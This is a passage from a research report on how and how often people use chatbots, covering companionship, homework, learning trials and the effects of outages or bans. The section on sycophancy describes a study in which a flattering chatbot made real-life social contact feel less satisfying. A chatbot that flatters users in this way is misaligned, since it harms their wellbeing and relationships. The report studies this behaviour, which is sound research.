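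Users also choose different chatbots for different purposes. People who want roleplay often choose open-weight models, since nobody can stop them from using a version that permits violent or sexual stories. Roleplay can therefore make up 0.4 percent of messages on ChatGPT and half of the text from open-weight models on OpenRouter. Neither figure is the share for chatbots in general, and estimating that share would also require data from companion apps, which people download specifically for company or roleplay.

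### Why online posts put therapy first

The writer Marc Zao-Sanders reached a very different result in a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, which ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference to his method. He collected posts from Reddit and Quora, along with online articles, and labeled them by hand, which they think probably gave an unrepresentative picture.

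People post about what surprises or moves them. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, 2,400 of them mainly for writing and 190 mainly for company. If one in 200 of the first group and one in ten of the second post about it, there will be 12 posts about writing and 19 about companionship. Companionship then ranks above writing by number of posts, although more than twelve times as many people use the chatbot mainly for writing.

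The posts behind such rankings could still show where some people have come to rely on chatbots most, though they are nearly worthless for estimating how many people rely on them in those ways. Someone who takes the trouble to write about a chatbot's help after a bereavement may care about it more than someone who has it shorten emails every day.

### People and messages the records leave out

OpenAI's figures exclude everyone known to be under 18, though many teenagers use chatbots for homework and some for company. They also exclude deleted accounts and people who opted out of having their conversations used to train models. The 2025 paper left out deleted conversations and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. These omissions may skew the results, because a person who has confided in a chatbot about a failing marriage, or written an erotic story with it, has more reason to delete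 the conversation than a person who has translated a menu. The true shares for personal reflection and roleplay are probably somewhat higher than 1.9 and 0.4 percent.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data. Independent researchers can rely on analyses that often address the companies' questions, or on public collections of conversations that lean towards casual use. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design studies of its data, but it collected the data itself.

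### How many people use chatbots, and how often

Surveys of the general population include people who never use chatbots. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45 percent a year earlier. They also estimated that the share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025. In a 40-hour week, 5.7 percent is a little over two hours, averaged over users and non-users.

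Late in 2025, a Gallup poll found that about 12 percent of American employees used AI daily at work and about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, while around half never used it there. In a 2025 survey of six countries by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, 34 percent of people had used a generative AI tool in the past week, nearly twice the share a year earlier. All these figures are about a year old or more, and the number of users has grown a good deal since.

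In 2025, Benedict Evans argued that much chatbot use was still shallow. He noted that OpenAI likes to report weekly users, whereas social networks learned to judge themselves by daily users. If chatbots can transform how people work, it is odd that so many people who have tried them use them only every week or two. People may need more time to change their habits, or most of them may get the benefit through other software with a model built in, instead of through a chatbot.

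OpenAI's numbers gave his argument some support. In July 2025, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each, or fewer than four a day. An average like this usually reflects a small group of heavy users and a large group who send only a few messages. OpenAI later reported a rise in messages among newer users, but that doesn't show whether the typical user has become a daily one.

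How often people use chatbots doesn't show how much they would miss them, and message counts are becoming a worse measure even of intensity of use as people hand over whole tasks. In Anthropic's records, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and office tools took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced one contained a single instruction. Judged by message counts, the Claude Code users would appear to have used the chatbot far less, although they had handed over more of the work.

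## Surveys and trials: companionship, roleplay and homework

The chatbot uses that critics most often call frivolous or improper are companionship, roleplay and homework. Usage records show how many messages these uses account for, but not how many people take part or how it affects them. Surveys and trials give a better idea of both. Many people have tried a chatbot for company, but few do so often. Students, by contrast, regularly use chatbots for homework, and some struggle when they have to work without one.

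### How many people use chatbots for company

Two 2025 surveys of Americans aged 13 to 17 seem to contradict each other. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about media, found that 72 percent had used an AI companion. A few months later, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 percent had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

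The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. Common Sense Media told teenagers that a companion could be an app such as Character.AI or Replika, or ChatGPT if they used it as a companion, and it gave roleplay with characters from a favourite show as an example. Someone who had roleplayed with a chatbot once, for ten minutes, would count as having used a companion. McClain and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked whether teenagers had ever used a chatbot for each of several purposes. The same roleplay would probably fall under "fun or entertainment", which 47 percent chose.

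Both headline figures also count people who tried something once. The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* breaks down the 72 percent by frequency. Thirteen percent of teenagers used companions daily, 21 percent a few times a week and 18 percent a few times a month. Common Sense Media called all three groups, 52 percent in total, regular users. Its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), described companions as "mainstream teen behavior". That phrase fairly describes trying them, but only about a third of teenagers used them every week.

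A newer survey shows the same drop between trying and regular use. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The table gives shares of the 86 percent who used any kind of AI, including image generators and the summaries in search results.

| Use of AI | Ever | At least weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 89% | 50% | 24% |
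| Schoolwork or homework | 85% | 48% | 21% |
| Creating images, stories, music or apps | 75% | 35% | 16% |
| Advice about health or body | 57% | 18% | 6% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 13% | 5% |

About one in four of the children who had ever used AI for schoolwork did so daily, compared with one in seven of those who had ever discussed their feelings with it. Only 5 percent of all the children would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, while 56 percent would go to a trusted adult and 32 percent to a friend. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 percent would go to a chatbot first.

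Adults follow a similar pattern. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about using AI for companionship, social interaction and emotional support. A third had used it for at least one of these in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most of these users turned to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used companion apps. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a higher share of such use among young adults than among older ones, but again does not report how often they do it.

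### Who keeps using a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 331 still used chatbots and 108 had stopped using Character.AI. That suggests three in four continued, but most of the original group never replied. The share for the whole group could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had stopped, to 91 percent, if they had all continued.

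The survey also recorded how each person used the service at the start. Each one-unit increase in intensity score was associated with almost twice the odds of still using a chatbot a year later, while using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference. This fits the view that heavy use predicts a technology's prospects better than whether the use looks frivolous.

Those who stayed also used chatbots in slightly more ways. At the start, 153 of the 331 described more than one kind of relationship with a chatbot, and a year later 180 did. The growth was in companionship, which 173 people mentioned at first and 217 a year later. The share who described the chatbot as a tool or assistant fell from 43.8 to 40.5 percent. The survey shows no sign that these users moved from play to work, though people who came to Character.AI for stories may have used another service for work, which the survey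 did not cover.

Companions may also be less habit-forming than people fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small, but without the word games for comparison, researchers might have mistaken an ordinary daily habit for one specific to chatbots.

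### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial with 981 adults. They asked each person to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. One personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the person was most grateful for, and a non-personal one was about how historical events shaped technology.

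The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use and "emotional dependence", meaning distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. This last scale measures feelings, so it covers only part of what this report calls dependence.

By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. But every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could have caused both changes. People who chatted longest each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent. The researchers did not assign chat time at random, however, so growing loneliness may have led people to chat more.

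People randomly assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent, than people who could choose any topic. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. These results do not fit the common picture of companionship.

All of these effects were small. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants chatted for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, although one averaged almost 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, notes that participants received $100 for completing the study. Most evidently chatted for about the required time and then stopped, so the trial is weak evidence about people who seek out a chatbot's company.

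Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by almost 12 points after personal conversations and did not rise after non-personal ones. But the group assigned to personal topics was already more open to AI at the start (31.6 versus 20.2 percent), a larger gap than chance usually produces in groups of this size. The analysis adjusts for each person's starting preference, but this may not fully correct for this difference.

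In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. A short trial of something that critics mock can therefore change people's preferences, at least briefly. But the alternative was a stranger, and most people discuss their troubles with someone they know.

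### Later trials

Trials that included a group without a chatbot have mostly found that chatbots bring no lasting relief from loneliness. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) reports a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

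In contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that over seven days people felt less lonely after each session with a companion, and less lonely than a control group on four of those days. This is compatible with the earlier finding if a chat lifts someone's mood for an hour without changing how lonely they are two weeks later.

Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in a much larger trial. They altered the inner workings of an open-weight model to make it more or less eager to befriend the user, and 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People felt better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this benefit shrank over the month, and those versions did not improve their emotional or social health. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, and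 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

By contrast, sadness at parting from the chatbot, a sign of attachment, rose over the month and was about 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person fell into this group for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one. A wish to continue is therefore not proof of value. The same problem arises with social media, where people keep using services that they say they would rather nobody had.

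The chatbot's behavior also matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics with a chatbot that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and others used no chatbot. People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, but they spent no less time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

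In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI assistants on the computers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and met more people face to face. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended.

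Yet 84.4 percent of these users said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the conversations they shared. Some explained that, without a chatbot, they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues. If that is the main reason, chatbots may affect people's social lives mostly through practical questions that few people would call frivolous, rather than through companionship.

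The trial included only people who had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded many of those who depend on chatbots most.

The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. People who felt less connected, on a broader and more stable measure, later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a loss of connection. Loneliness may therefore lead to chatbot use at least as much as chatbot use leads to loneliness.

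### When a companion changed or disappeared

Users' reaction to a change in Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, was an early sign of how much some of them relied on their companions. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children. The same month, Luka removed erotic roleplay for everyone. Many users said their companion had become cold or turned into somebody else, and moderators of a Replika forum posted advice on preventing suicide. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

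Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. The more users thought their companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned it and the less they valued the new version. In further studies, active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of various other products. These users had stayed with the app, so the findings do not describe everyone who tried it.

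OpenAI had a similar experience on a larger scale in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many ChatGPT users were used to the old model, and after protests OpenAI restored it for paying users. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests ran under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had given the model a name and a personality. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." GPT-5 did the same jobs and was available immediately, but this user didn't see it as a substitute.

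Other complaints were about quality or how OpenAI handled the change. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English. A Japanese user cried all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 15 percent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, another 15 percent their trust in OpenAI, 11 percent organising the campaign, and 10 percent users' rights.

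Users also described the newer models as "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, people may have missed a familiar manner, which a replacement can lack even when it is just as kind.

It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be at most about 800,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. That figure leaves out free users who had wanted to keep the model, because only paying users could choose it by then. Even so, the protests came from a small minority of ChatGPT's users. Their loss was severe, but it would hardly show in an average over all users.

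### Limits on minors

Companies and governments have restricted children's use of companions more than any other use of chatbots. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025, after several families sued it over harm to their children. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. It later began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, so it can limit romantic, sexual and violent roleplay on accounts that seem to belong to minors.

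New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Under California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break, and must take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Both laws allow minors to use companions, but the GUARD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companions for minors. Since March 2026 Australia has required companion services to keep sexual material and content about self-harm away from under-18s.

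Lawmakers treat companion chatbots much as they now treat social media, as something children find too hard to stop using. These limits will also make future surveys harder to interpret, because a fall in teenagers' use of companions could reflect age checks as easily as boredom. A follow-up of the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI in November 2025 would be more useful. It would show whether most of them moved to another companion within weeks, which would mean they had come to rely on chatbots for companionship, or went back to games and friends, which would mean they had not.

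### How much schoolwork involves a chatbot

Homework is a far more regular use. McClain and colleagues found that 54 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork by the autumn of 2025. Ten percent used them for all or most of their schoolwork, 21 percent for some of it and 23 percent for a little.

Later surveys give higher figures, although the questions differ. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, a spring 2026 survey, 70 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used AI tools for schoolwork. The research organisation RAND found that the share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, reported in 2026 that 94 percent of undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 53 percent two years earlier.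 HEPI's figure covers any kind of help, including asking for an explanation of a concept.

Much of this use would not count as cheating. Among the teenagers in Common Sense Media's spring survey who used AI for schoolwork, 77 percent used it for help other than getting answers, such as checking their work. A quarter of those using AI for schoolwork, or about one in six of all teenagers surveyed, handed in an AI answer unchanged. An overlapping 31 percent of users rewrote an answer to sound like their own.

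Chatbot use rises and falls with the school year. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about 10 percent in June 2023, as many schools and universities finished for the summer, though fading novelty may also have contributed. The winter drop in coursework on Claude fits the same pattern. The pattern is good evidence that students use chatbots for practical tasks, but it gives little reason to expect that they would keep using them without school.

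In the March 2026 survey, 16 percent of the children who used AI for homework had trouble starting or finishing their homework when they could not use it, as did 28 percent of those who used it daily for homework. Of all the children who used AI, 20 percent expected that giving it up completely for a month would be hard, including 4 percent who expected it to be very hard. They may have overestimated or underestimated the difficulty.

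Blocking chatbots at school does not always work. In the spring survey, 44 percent of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59 percent of that group used their own device instead.

### What students can do once the chatbot is gone

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic and the pupils then practised on their own. Some had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest had a tutor version. The researchers had given the tutor version the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to offer hints and withhold the answer. Afterwards all the pupils took an exam without help, to test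 whether the chatbots had taught them or only helped them practise.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the pupils with books. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils with books. Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for answers, and they did not realise that they had learned less.

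Common Sense Media overstates this trial's results when it says that tutoring models led to higher grades and better retention. The tutor version raised marks only while pupils had access to it. On the exam, it avoided most of the harm but brought no clear gain.

Later trials have shown both harm and benefit. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, built an AI tutor for two lessons of a Harvard physics course and taught 194 students partly with the tutor at home and partly in class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class. In Barcaui's Brazilian trial (2025), *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, 120 undergraduates studied a topic with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar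 programming library, half of them with an AI assistant.

| Trial | Help during learning | Result on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | 17% lower than with books |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that gave hints | About the same as with books |
| Kestin and colleagues | Tutor built for the course | Over twice the gain from a class |
| Barcaui | Plain ChatGPT | 57.5% correct, against 68.5% without it |
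| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant | 50% correct, against 67% without it |

The design of the help seems to matter more than whether an AI provides it. People who could get a finished answer learned less, and people whose tutor made them work did as well or better. The trials differ in subject, country and length, and the Harvard students were unusually well prepared, so the results in the table cannot be combined into an average effect. They also provide little evidence of what students do by choice. Most of the teenagers in the spring survey who used AI for schoolwork used general tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14 percent used a dedicated tutor.

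Even brief help from AI may make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,222 people, some of whom had an AI assistant for about ten minutes. After losing it, those people solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout.

These results complicate the idea that deep adoption shows a technology is valuable. A pupil who never learns to solve an equation without a chatbot will lose more when it is gone than one who does, and so depends on it more. By this report's definition, the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial created more dependence than the tutor version, although the tutor version helped more. Measured dependence can therefore rise because a tool is useful or because its users have lost, or never gained, the ability to manage without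 it. To tell which, researchers need to compare users who lose the tool with people who never had it, as Bastani and colleagues did.

### From homework to working life

Homework seems the improper use most likely to lead to deep adoption. Students write, summarise and analyse for school, and many will do the same in offices. If they keep using chatbots for these tasks, a practice teachers now complain about would become ordinary office work within a few years.

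Showing that using a chatbot at school leads to deeper use at work would take a study that follows the same people from school into jobs. Ideally, researchers would give some schools or universities a chatbot earlier than others, at random, and compare the graduates two or three years into their careers. Without random timing, the students who use chatbots most might be those who are headed for office jobs. The researchers would count the work tasks each graduate used AI for and test how well each one worked without it. The study would have to include graduates who took jobs with no use for a chatbot.

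No published study appears to have done this, and until recently nobody could have, because students who began a four-year degree in the autumn of ChatGPT's release graduated only in 2026. Partial tests are possible. For example, the California State University system began giving ChatGPT to its more than 460,000 students in 2025, and researchers could compare its graduates with those of similar universities that provided it later or not at all. The contrast would be weak, because students everywhere can use the free version.

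Age comparisons suggest that school may not be a necessary step toward using chatbots. In the Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 54 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots to search for information, as did 53 percent of those aged 30 to 49, almost none of whom could have used a chatbot for homework as teenagers. The older group may have learned at work, from friends or from their own children. Employers also decide which tools their staff can use, so graduates who never used a chatbot at school may be given one in their first week of work.

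## Outages, bans and prices: what people lose when a technology is taken away

In the Turkish maths trial, the pupils' reliance on a chatbot became visible only when they had to take the exam without it. Strikes, fires and government bans have taken technologies away from much larger groups. These events test dependence most directly, because hours of use only measure what people do while they still have the technology.

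The effects of losing a technology depend heavily on how long the loss lasts. If a bakery's telephone fails for an afternoon, most customers ring again the next day. If it fails for three weeks, some order their cakes elsewhere. After a year the bakery has either found another way to take orders or closed. A short outage can therefore understate dependence, because people put things off, or overstate it, because nobody has had time to find a substitute. Permanent loss would be a better test, but companies usually withdraw a popular technology only once something better exists, as with Minitel. Most of the evidence comes from losses of a few days or weeks, and from experiments that ask people to name a price for giving a technology up.

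### A city without newspapers

On June 30, 1945, delivery workers at eight major New York newspapers went on strike, and for 17 days most readers could not get their usual paper. In a chapter of Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Communications Research, 1948-1949* (1949), Bernard Berelson describes 60 long interviews that Columbia University researchers conducted in Manhattan after the first week. Pollsters were also asking New Yorkers how much they missed the papers, but Berelson suspected that people gave answers that sounded respectable.

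Almost everyone told his interviewers that reading newspapers was very important, mostly because papers inform people about public affairs. But when asked which stories from the week before the strike they missed being able to follow, almost half could not name one, and some named a murder case. Only about a third named a serious event, usually the war in the Far East.

Yet people did miss their papers. Half could name something they did less well without them, such as choosing a radio programme or a film, shopping without the advertisements, or keeping up with funeral notices. Some missed the company, including one woman who did not socialise much and said the gossip columnists had become "part of your family". At least half described reading the paper as a habit, and people who missed it more as the week went on outnumbered those who missed it less by about two to one.

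The radio was still broadcasting the news, and people could identify the main stories of the strike period about as well as earlier ones. So they had a fair substitute for the news, the most respectable part of the newspaper, but a poor one for the gossip columns and cinema listings, which may explain much of what they missed. Berelson offered his results as hypotheses because his sample was small and well educated and the week was quiet for news.

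Surveys for newspaper associations, which had an interest in the result, were more flattering to newspapers. Nelson Evening Mail's *Strike Survey* (1945) reports that 76 percent of the public were dissatisfied with radio as a complete news service, rising to 89 percent after the second week. Both sources suggest that people missed newspapers more as time passed, rather than simply losing the habit.

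### Three weeks without a telephone

On February 27, 1975, a cable fire in a New York Telephone building on Second Avenue cut off about 175,000 customers across some 300 blocks of Manhattan. The company restored service in 23 days. Such a job usually takes up to two years, according to BellTel Retirees' *Miracle on Second Avenue*.

Alan Wurtzel and Colin Turner surveyed just under 200 residents once their telephones worked again. Their title, "What Missing the Extension Means", alludes to Berelson. Residents missed calls to and from friends and relatives most. About two thirds said they had felt isolated or uneasy, and nearly half said life had felt less hectic, so some people felt both.

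Other evidence from the time points more to safety. A contributor to TELECOM Digest, a mailing list about telephones, checked the New York Times reports on the fire and found that shopkeepers and residents worried more about calling the police than about losing business. Many burglar alarms also needed a telephone line. In a pilot survey of 138 adults in Ontario, emergencies were the most common answer for the telephone's main advantage, although only 28.2 percent gave it (Singer and Thompson, 1975, *The Social Functions of the Telephone*).

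The loss of everyday chats is hard to compare with the loss of emergency calls, because people chat every day but need an ambulance perhaps once in ten years. Suppose someone without a telephone for three weeks misses 20 chats worth $2 each, a loss of $40. Suppose there is also a 1 in 200 chance of an emergency in which not having a telephone does $10,000 of harm, an average loss of $50. With these invented numbers the two losses are about equal, but a survey would mostly pick up the lost chats, because nearly everyone would have missed a chat and hardly anyone would have needed an ambulance.

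A survey of residents also leaves out what shops, clinics and offices lost. But a large part of what households lost was social calls, which the telephone companies had once discouraged.

### Putting a price on the loss

Fires and strikes are rare, so economists have looked for a way to measure the same loss at any time. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked each person a single question, such as whether they would give up all search engines for a year in return for a sum that varied at random from person to person. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the median price is the sum that half would accept. The researchers asked about whole categories, so nobody could switch from one search engine to another.

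| Service | Median price for a year without it, United States, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Instant messaging | $155 |

The three most valued services are mostly practical, and the researchers suggest that many people need them for their jobs. But people value video, a form of amusement, more than online shopping.

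The low price Americans put on messaging is weak evidence that they don't value chatter, because they could still text, email or ring their friends. When the researchers ran the experiment with students in a European laboratory, the median price for giving up WhatsApp for a month was €536, compared with €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter. Telephone managers in 1909 would have considered much of this messaging gossip, but students said they used WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates, and did not want to be cut off from all of them at once.

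The yearly prices are rough because the people surveyed didn't actually have to give anything up. In a separate Facebook experiment, researchers told people that they would carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200, paying that person only after checking that they had stayed off Facebook for a month. The median price was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. Twelve months at the 2017 price would come to $453, more than the $322 for all social media together, perhaps partly because the yearly survey covered internet users in general, while the experiment covered only Facebook users. The order of the services is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because a second method, in which people picked the best and worst options from lists, produced a very similar ranking.

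### Paying people to leave social media

The price people ask for giving up a technology reflects what they expect to lose. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) compared that expectation with what happened when people left Facebook. Before the 2018 American elections, they recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and asked how much money each would want to stay off it for four weeks. The median was about $100. From those who would accept $102, they randomly chose some to deactivate their accounts.

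People who were paid to stay off Facebook for a month gained about an hour a day, and spent part of it watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were slightly happier, by 0.09 of a standard deviation. After the month ended, they still used Facebook less than the comparison group, and the payment they wanted for staying off it another month fell by up to 14 percent.

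People had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook, but on average they were slightly happier without it. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, which would make any price a poor guide to dependence. Or they may have valued Facebook for reasons other than happiness, such as keeping up with the news. The trial could not include people who wanted more than $102. They probably depended on Facebook most, so the small gain in happiness may not apply to them.

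Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested whether network effects keep people on apps that they would rather nobody had. In an experiment with real payments, they asked more than a thousand American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But the average user would have paid $28 for everyone at the university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

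The method therefore separates use from value. The 1975 fire resembles the second situation more than the first, because whole neighbourhoods lost the telephone together. That may be why some residents enjoyed the quiet, although most still missed their friends.

### Italy's ban and the early outages

Chatbots have had both bans and outages. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's mass collection of personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Economists compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and reached three different conclusions about the ban's effect.

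*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the hourly output of GitHub users in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. The two groups had followed nearly the same daily pattern before the ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways around the block increased. Their larger follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no clear overall effect, and less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban.

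The three studies used different groups of people, measures of output and numbers of days, so no single figure is very reliable. The 8.7 percent loss is also an average over all programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them had been using it, the users alone would have lost about 35 percent of their output, which seems high for a program released four months earlier.

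A small effect would not be surprising either. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, stayed available, and that programmers could easily get around the block. The ban therefore tested how much they depended on one website rather than on AI tools in general, and the quick recovery suggests they did not depend on that website much.

Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that trading in American shares dropped during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were already using ChatGPT to digest announcements. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that, during Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9 percent lower than less exposed ones. Share prices reflect the losses investors expected from the ban, which may have been larger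 than the actual losses.

All of this describes 2023, when chatbots could do much less and far fewer people used them, so it is weak evidence of how people would cope without them today.

### Four days without any chatbot

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. Six were university students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. All ten kept a diary of each moment when they wanted to use a chatbot.

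People found substitutes for most tasks, but did not like them. They went back to ordinary search engines and found it tiresome to choose keywords. Some asked colleagues, though they worried about being a burden, and two found their colleagues' help better than the chatbot's. One participant stopped polishing her English in messages to her professor. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". One student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment.

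Participants postponed several tasks, and one student planned to start some work only after the study. As with the bakery's afternoon outage, the four days were too short to show what people would have lost in a month. The study also partly supports the argument that losing a tool can do good. People felt that their work was more their own, and they understood it better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves.

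Oh and colleagues conclude that chatbots have become infrastructure for office work, something people notice only when it breaks. They cite the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline. But they chose ten people who already scored high on a scale of dependence, so the study can describe what heavy dependence is like but not how common it is. The 200 diary entries don't show how common it is either, because the study required five a day from each person for four days.

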